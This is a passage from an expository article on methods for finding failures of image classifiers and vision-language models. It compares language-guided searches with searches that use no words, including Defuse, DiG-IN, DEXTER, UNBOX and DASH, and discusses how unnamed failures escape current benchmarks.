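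A method with a fixed list cannot name anything outside it, as with Domino and "a fly on a flower". Limiting the length of names has a similar effect. *SpurLens* (2025) searches for misleading cues in vision-language models by using GPT-4 to propose objects and background elements that often appear with a class. The prompt asks for names of fewer than two words, which allows "snow" but excludes "wet road".

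Even the right phrase does not help if the auditing models cannot find or generate images that match it. *SpurLens* drops features that its object detector would struggle to find, such as "sunlight", so it would miss a model's failures in strong sunlight. CLIP would similarly struggle to find images of "a dog facing left". Generators also make mistakes. When Wiles and colleagues asked Imagen for a saltshaker with a slice of lemon on its side, it produced a picture with a lemon but no visible saltshaker.

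Sometimes no short phrase describes the cause of a failure. In one generated picture that Wiles and colleagues examined, the classifier labelled a crayfish as a chainlink fence. Flamingo's caption described an orange crayfish in fine detail, facing the camera, with two antennae. The caption was accurate, but it left out whatever misled the classifier, so new pictures made from it would probably not cause the same mistake. The team thought the reason was obvious from the picture but hard to put into a short caption.

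Words did capture part of this failure. In the team's main experiment, adding "it is in a net" made the same mistake far more common, but the classifier still made it on fewer than 2% of the pictures. Those pictures presumably differ from the rest in some way the phrase leaves out, such as the spacing of the mesh or how much of the crayfish the net covers.

LANCE edits photographs by editing their captions, and Prabhu and colleagues acknowledge that the method may exclude "more abstract perturbations that are not easily expressible in words". For example, editing a caption can add a net to a photograph but cannot make the mesh slightly wider.

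### How a poor phrase can hide a large failure

An invented example shows what happens when the best available phrase fits the cause only loosely. Suppose 2% of a class's images contain a certain texture. The model fails on 60% of the images with the texture and 5% of the others, so its overall failure rate is

0.02 × 60% + 0.98 × 5% = 6.1%

Nobody has a word for the texture. The closest phrase is "on gravel", and 6% of the images that fit it have the texture. The failure rate on those images is

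0.06 × 60% + 0.94 × 5% = 8.3%

The gap is 2.2 percentage points, so a search that requires a gap of 10 points rejects the phrase. Yet the texture itself adds 55 points to the failure rate. In general, if p is the share of the phrase's images that have the texture, q is the share of all images that have it and d is the texture's effect, then

gap = (p − q) × d

To reach 10 points here, p would have to be about 20%, so the texture would have to be ten times as common in the images that fit the phrase as in the whole class.

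Testing more images would not make the phrase a better description of the failure. With 40 photographs on gravel, the model would make about 3.3 errors where 2.4 would be normal, a difference too small to detect reliably. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 1,000 photographs, and the error rate would still be only 2.2 percentage points above normal.

Lowering the threshold would admit the phrase, but the result would be misleading, because the model does no worse than usual on gravel without the texture. If an engineer collected 1,000 more photographs on gravel to retrain the model, only about 60 of them would have the texture.

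A more specific description can help. If 25% of the images of wet gravel in shade had the texture, the model would fail on 18.8% of them and the phrase would pass the threshold. PRIME's combinations of tags can find descriptions like this if the test set has enough matching images. The description would still not identify the cause, but it would help an engineer find many more useful photographs.

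### Search methods that start without words

Some methods search for failures directly in the space of images and leave any description until later. *Defuse* (Slack, Rauschmayr and Kenthapadi, 2021) uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called a latent code, and can decode such a list back into an image. Defuse adds a little random noise to the code of each training image and decodes the result into a slightly different image. If the classifier's answer for the new image differs from the original's true label, Defuse keeps the new image as a likely failure.

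Defuse then clusters the codes of these failures with a mixture model that also infers the number of clusters. Several people look at ten images from each cluster. If the classifier is wrong on more than half of them, the cluster counts as a failure and every image in it receives the same correct label. Nobody has to describe what the images have in common. Defuse found 19 such clusters for a classifier of handwritten digits (MNIST), six for house numbers (SVHN) and eight for German traffic signs. In one cluster the classifier read thin sixes as ones, and in another it mistook 50 km/h signs for 80 km/h signs.

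Other methods start from features inside the audited model. The last layers of a classifier contain units, often called neurons, that respond strongly to particular visual patterns. Earlier researchers sorted some of these units by hand, according to whether they respond to the object or to something incidental. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) makes such patterns easier to see by generating images that maximize or minimize a chosen unit's response.

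Doing this by changing the pixels directly usually produces adversarial examples, in which noise that people hardly notice changes the classifier's answer. DiG-IN instead adjusts Stable Diffusion's starting noise and the embeddings of the prompt and the empty prompt at each step, and the generator keeps the result looking like a photograph.

The team edited a real photograph of a fiddler crab to increase one unit's response while discouraging changes to the crab, and more sand appeared. Reducing the response removed the sand. Both edits greatly changed the classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab". In another network, the team found four units that each respond to a different kind of water. The word "water" would cover all four, so a search using it could not identify which of them the classifier relies on for a given class.

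DiG-IN also searches for whole images that expose a failure. It takes two classifiers, f and g, and looks for an image x that one of them assigns to class y and the other does not:

maximise p_f(y | x) − p_g(y | x)

The second classifier takes the place of a label. When Augustin and colleagues compared CLIP with a ConvNeXt network trained on ImageNet, the search produced images of waffles, stone bridges and spoons on wooden tables, which CLIP labelled "waffle iron", "steel arch bridge" and "wooden spoon" respectively. They then searched LAION-5B with phrases such as "an image of a spoon on a wooden table" and found real photographs that caused the same errors. In ImageNet's own validation set, CLIP labelled 14% of the viaducts as steel arch bridges.

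Disagreement between two classifiers does not show which one is wrong. The search also produced images of empty wine glasses that ConvNeXt labelled "goblet" and a vision transformer labelled "red wine". Both labels were wrong, because the images showed nothing from ImageNet's list of classes.

Augustin and colleagues designed DiG-IN to find failures that existing datasets hardly cover and that have no textual description. But the CLIP errors and Defuse's thin sixes are easy to describe once someone has seen the pictures. These examples show that a search without words can find failures nobody had thought to look for, but not that it can find failures nobody can describe. They may be unrepresentative, since papers tend to illustrate their methods with failures that readers can recognise.

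Later methods of this kind use words in the search again. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the prompt itself, which must consist of real words. The language model BERT fills the blanks in a sentence, guided by a learned set of numbers placed before the sentence. DEXTER adjusts those numbers until the generated images strongly activate the chosen class or unit. A vision-language model then captions the images and writes a report. For one ResNet-50, DEXTER illustrated the five most active features for "dog sled", and none of them included a sled.

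*UNBOX* (2026) also refines a prompt, but uses only the classifier's output probabilities, so it works on models whose internals are hidden. For the class "daisy", it showed a classifier focusing on background vegetation instead of the flower. The paper suggests that some of its lower similarity scores may reflect a bias in the classifier rather than a weakness of the method. A poor description would also lower the score, so telling the two apart would require testing the suspected bias on photographs.

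The table compares what these methods need and return. It includes the failure direction from an earlier section, which Jain and colleagues compute with an SVM. A gradient shows how a small change in the input would change the model's output, and computing it requires access to the model's internals.

| Method | Needs from the audited model | Returns | Use of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defuse | predictions | clusters of generated images, with one correct label each | class labels only |
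| Failure direction | predictions on labelled images | a score that ranks any image | optional captions |
| DiG-IN | gradients | single images | a starting prompt |
| DASH, with optimisation | gradients | clusters of real photographs | 50 starting prompts |
| DEXTER | gradients | images, prompt words and a report | throughout |
| UNBOX | output probabilities | images and a list of words | throughout |

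### Comparisons with language-guided search

DASH offers the most direct comparison, because it runs the same search with and without optimised images. For each of 380 objects, a Llama language model writes 50 prompts for scenes that might make the audited model see the object when it is absent. The version called DASH-LLM uses these prompts as search queries. The other, DASH-OPT, turns each prompt into an image and adjusts the generator's inputs to reduce

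L = −log p(yes | x) − log(1 − p_det(x))

Here p(yes | x) is the probability that the audited model answers "yes" when asked whether image x shows the object, and p_det(x) is a separate object detector's confidence that it does. The second term stops the search from drawing the object itself. If the audited model says "yes" with probability 0.5 and the detector's confidence is 0.1, the loss is about 0.8. If the generator drew a leopard, the two values might rise to 0.99 and 0.9, and the loss to about 2.3.

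Both versions use CLIP to retrieve the 20 closest web photographs for each query. They keep those for which the audited model answers "yes" and the detector does not find the object, then retrieve 50 similar photographs for each to check that the mistake recurs. They then cluster the photographs that pass. The table shows the totals for three audited models, two of them versions of the open model LLaVA-NeXT.

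| Audited model | Photographs, DASH-LLM | Photographs, DASH-OPT | Clusters, DASH-LLM | Clusters, DASH-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 99,300 | 221,700 | 1,892 | 3,895 |
| LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna | 162,400 | 252,000 | 3,632 | 4,632 |
| LLaVA-NeXT Mistral | 78,500 | 133,800 | 2,001 | 3,229 |

The optimised images led to 1.3 to 2.1 times as many clusters as the written prompts from the same number of queries. For the object "dam", the written prompts led to four clusters of waterfalls and water surfaces. The optimised images led to these too, along with orange leaves, cartoon frogs, bare feet and a park bench.

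The failures that DASH-OPT found were also more specific to the audited model. Augustin and colleagues tested each set of photographs on eight other vision-language models. In 22 of the 24 comparisons, the photographs from DASH-OPT fooled the other model less often than those from DASH-LLM. This makes sense, because DASH-LLM's language model writes its prompts without information about the audited model.

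The written prompts were at a disadvantage, though, because DASH-LLM never revises them based on what worked, whereas AdaVision revises its topics. A language model given the results might close some of the gap with DASH-OPT by writing new prompts. DASH-OPT also starts from the same 50 prompts, so the comparison is between language alone and language plus optimisation. It still depends on CLIP to retrieve the photographs for its clusters, so both versions could miss a failure that CLIP's embeddings do not capture.

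Most of the extra clusters are also easy to describe in ordinary words, such as "beads" and "orange leaves", even if the reason for the mistake is unclear. The comparison is therefore good evidence that language models fail to propose many phrases, but much weaker evidence about failures that no phrase describes.

DEXTER provides some evidence on that second question. Carnemolla and colleagues compared it with DiffExplainer, an earlier method that optimises the numbers the generator receives in place of a prompt. Those numbers need not correspond to any words. In a study, 100 people saw images from both methods next to heat maps of where the classifier focused, and judged what kind of similarity they had. They preferred DEXTER for the meaning and context of the scene, and DiffExplainer for shape, texture and colour. This would be expected if words are good at naming objects and settings but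 poor at conveying visual detail. However, the study did not measure whether either method found more failures.

The team also generated 100 images from each method's prompts for 30 ImageNet classes and measured how strongly the images activated the class. The average score was 75 for DEXTER's words, 65 for the plain class name, 60 for descriptions by ChatGPT and 40 for captions from DiffExplainer. DiffExplainer's score may mostly reflect what the captions lost, because the images were generated from captions instead of the original wordless prompts.

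For the 15 classes chosen for their misleading features, DEXTER scored 63 and the class name scored 43. The scores varied so much between classes that a gap of this size could be due to chance.

### Acting on a failure without a name

The first of two practical arguments for language-guided search is that words make an enormous search manageable. Prabhu and colleagues argue that images can vary in a vast number of ways, and that captions narrow the search by keeping the main visual concepts and leaving out irrelevant detail. Captions do narrow the search, but so can other representations, such as the lists of only 10 or 15 numbers that Defuse searches. Words do not guarantee a small search, since REVELIO's 30 driving concepts allow about a billion combinations. The detail that a caption leaves out may also be the cause of the failure, as with the texture on gravel.

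Several experiments have repaired models using groups of images that nobody had named. This contradicts the other argument, that people can do little about a failure they cannot describe.

Slack and colleagues generated new images from each Defuse cluster, gave them the cluster's correct label and trained the classifier on them alongside its original data. The table shows accuracy on other images from the same clusters and on the ordinary test set.

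| Classifier | Clusters, before | Clusters, after | Test set, before | Test set, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 29.1% | 96.4% | 98.3% | 99.1% |
| House numbers | 31.2% | 99.9% | 93.2% | 92.8% |
| Traffic signs | 27.8% | 85.6% | 98.7% | 97.7% |

The gains are large, but they apply to images from the same generator. On average, only 67% of the people labelling the house numbers chose the majority label for images in the failure clusters, compared with 83% for other images, so some of these "failures" may be digits that are hard for anyone to read. For traffic signs, the share of errors on real test images rose from 1.3% to 2.3%. Without a description of what changed, an engineer would find it hard to tell which signs had become harder for the classifier.

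Jain and colleagues also used the failure direction to choose real images for training. They scored every image in an unused pool and added those that looked most like the model's typical mistakes to the training set. For the CIFAR-100 classes with a depleted subclass, this raised accuracy on that subclass more than adding random images or the images on which the model was least confident did. Overall accuracy stayed about the same. They also generated images from the direction itself, without a caption, and the model did worse on these than on ordinary generated images.

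Augustin and colleagues fine-tuned PaliGemma to answer "no" on photographs from the DASH clusters, and also trained it on photographs that did show the objects. Its accuracy rose from 56.4% to 68.0% on a new test they built from other DASH photographs. The improvement carried over only slightly to three tests from other researchers, where scores rose by 2.2 and 0.3 points on two and fell by 0.8 on the third.

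In the gravel example, an engineer could do better without the phrase. If 10,000 new labelled images contained 610 errors, about 120 of the errors (20%) would involve the texture. Collecting the model's errors would give a higher share of useful images than collecting photographs on gravel, where the share is 6%, but it would require 10,000 labels. An embedding that recorded the texture could greatly reduce the work. If 40% of the images closest to a few known failures had the texture, 1,000 of them would supply 400 useful examples.

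Naming a failure matters more when people have to act on it. A company cannot warn drivers about a failure it can identify only by a cluster number, and if there is no pool of images to draw from, a photographer needs to know what to photograph. In the chest X-rays, Jain's team could link the failure to how patients were positioned only after someone noticed what the flagged images had in common. A name also lets other researchers test for the failure on their own images.

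A slice's name is not always a reliable guide to what to photograph, because three people who looked at the same slice gave equivalent descriptions only a quarter of the time. Sending the photographer twenty example images with the phrase would reduce the risk of collecting the wrong images.

### Why planted failures do not measure the gap

Researchers usually score search methods on planted failures. In practice, they choose these failures from attributes that a dataset already records, such as a bird's background or a person's gender, which all have short names. Waterbirds, CelebA and Domino's benchmark work this way. The reference slices for GH-ESD came from real errors, but three experts still had to be able to describe them.

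A score on such a benchmark measures how often a method finds failures that have names. Let n be the share of a model's real failures that have a short name, r the share of those that the method finds, and u the share it finds of the rest. The share it finds overall is

n × r + (1 − n) × u

Suppose a method finds 80% of the failures that have names and none of the others. It finds 72% of all failures if 90% of them have names, but only 32% if 40% do. Its benchmark score is 80% in both cases, and nobody has measured what share of any real classifier's failures have names.

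Planted failures also make naming easier, because researchers can include the right name in the list of captions, as Jain and colleagues did for CIFAR-100. The team planted nothing in CIFAR-10, so it had no labels for the groups it found there. One group was captioned as white cats on grass. To check the caption, the team ranked the cat photographs by their CLIP similarity to it and found lower accuracy among the most similar ones. This supports the caption, but the search, the naming and the check all used CLIP embeddings. If the real cause had been something that those embeddings barely capture, the check could not have revealed it.

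After a repair based on DEXTER's words, accuracy on the worst group was 91.3% on CelebA and 90.5% on Waterbirds, about as high as after a repair that used the true group labels. But an ordinary word names the shortcut in each benchmark, so the results don't measure how much the restriction to real words limits DEXTER.

A benchmark could include failures that have no name. Researchers could blend a faint random pattern into 2% of the training images and give those images wrong labels, or make the label depend on which camera took the picture and hide the camera records from the search. They could then score each search by precision-at-10, as Domino's benchmark does for named slices. Adding named failures of the same size and frequency would show how much each method depends on a failure having a name.
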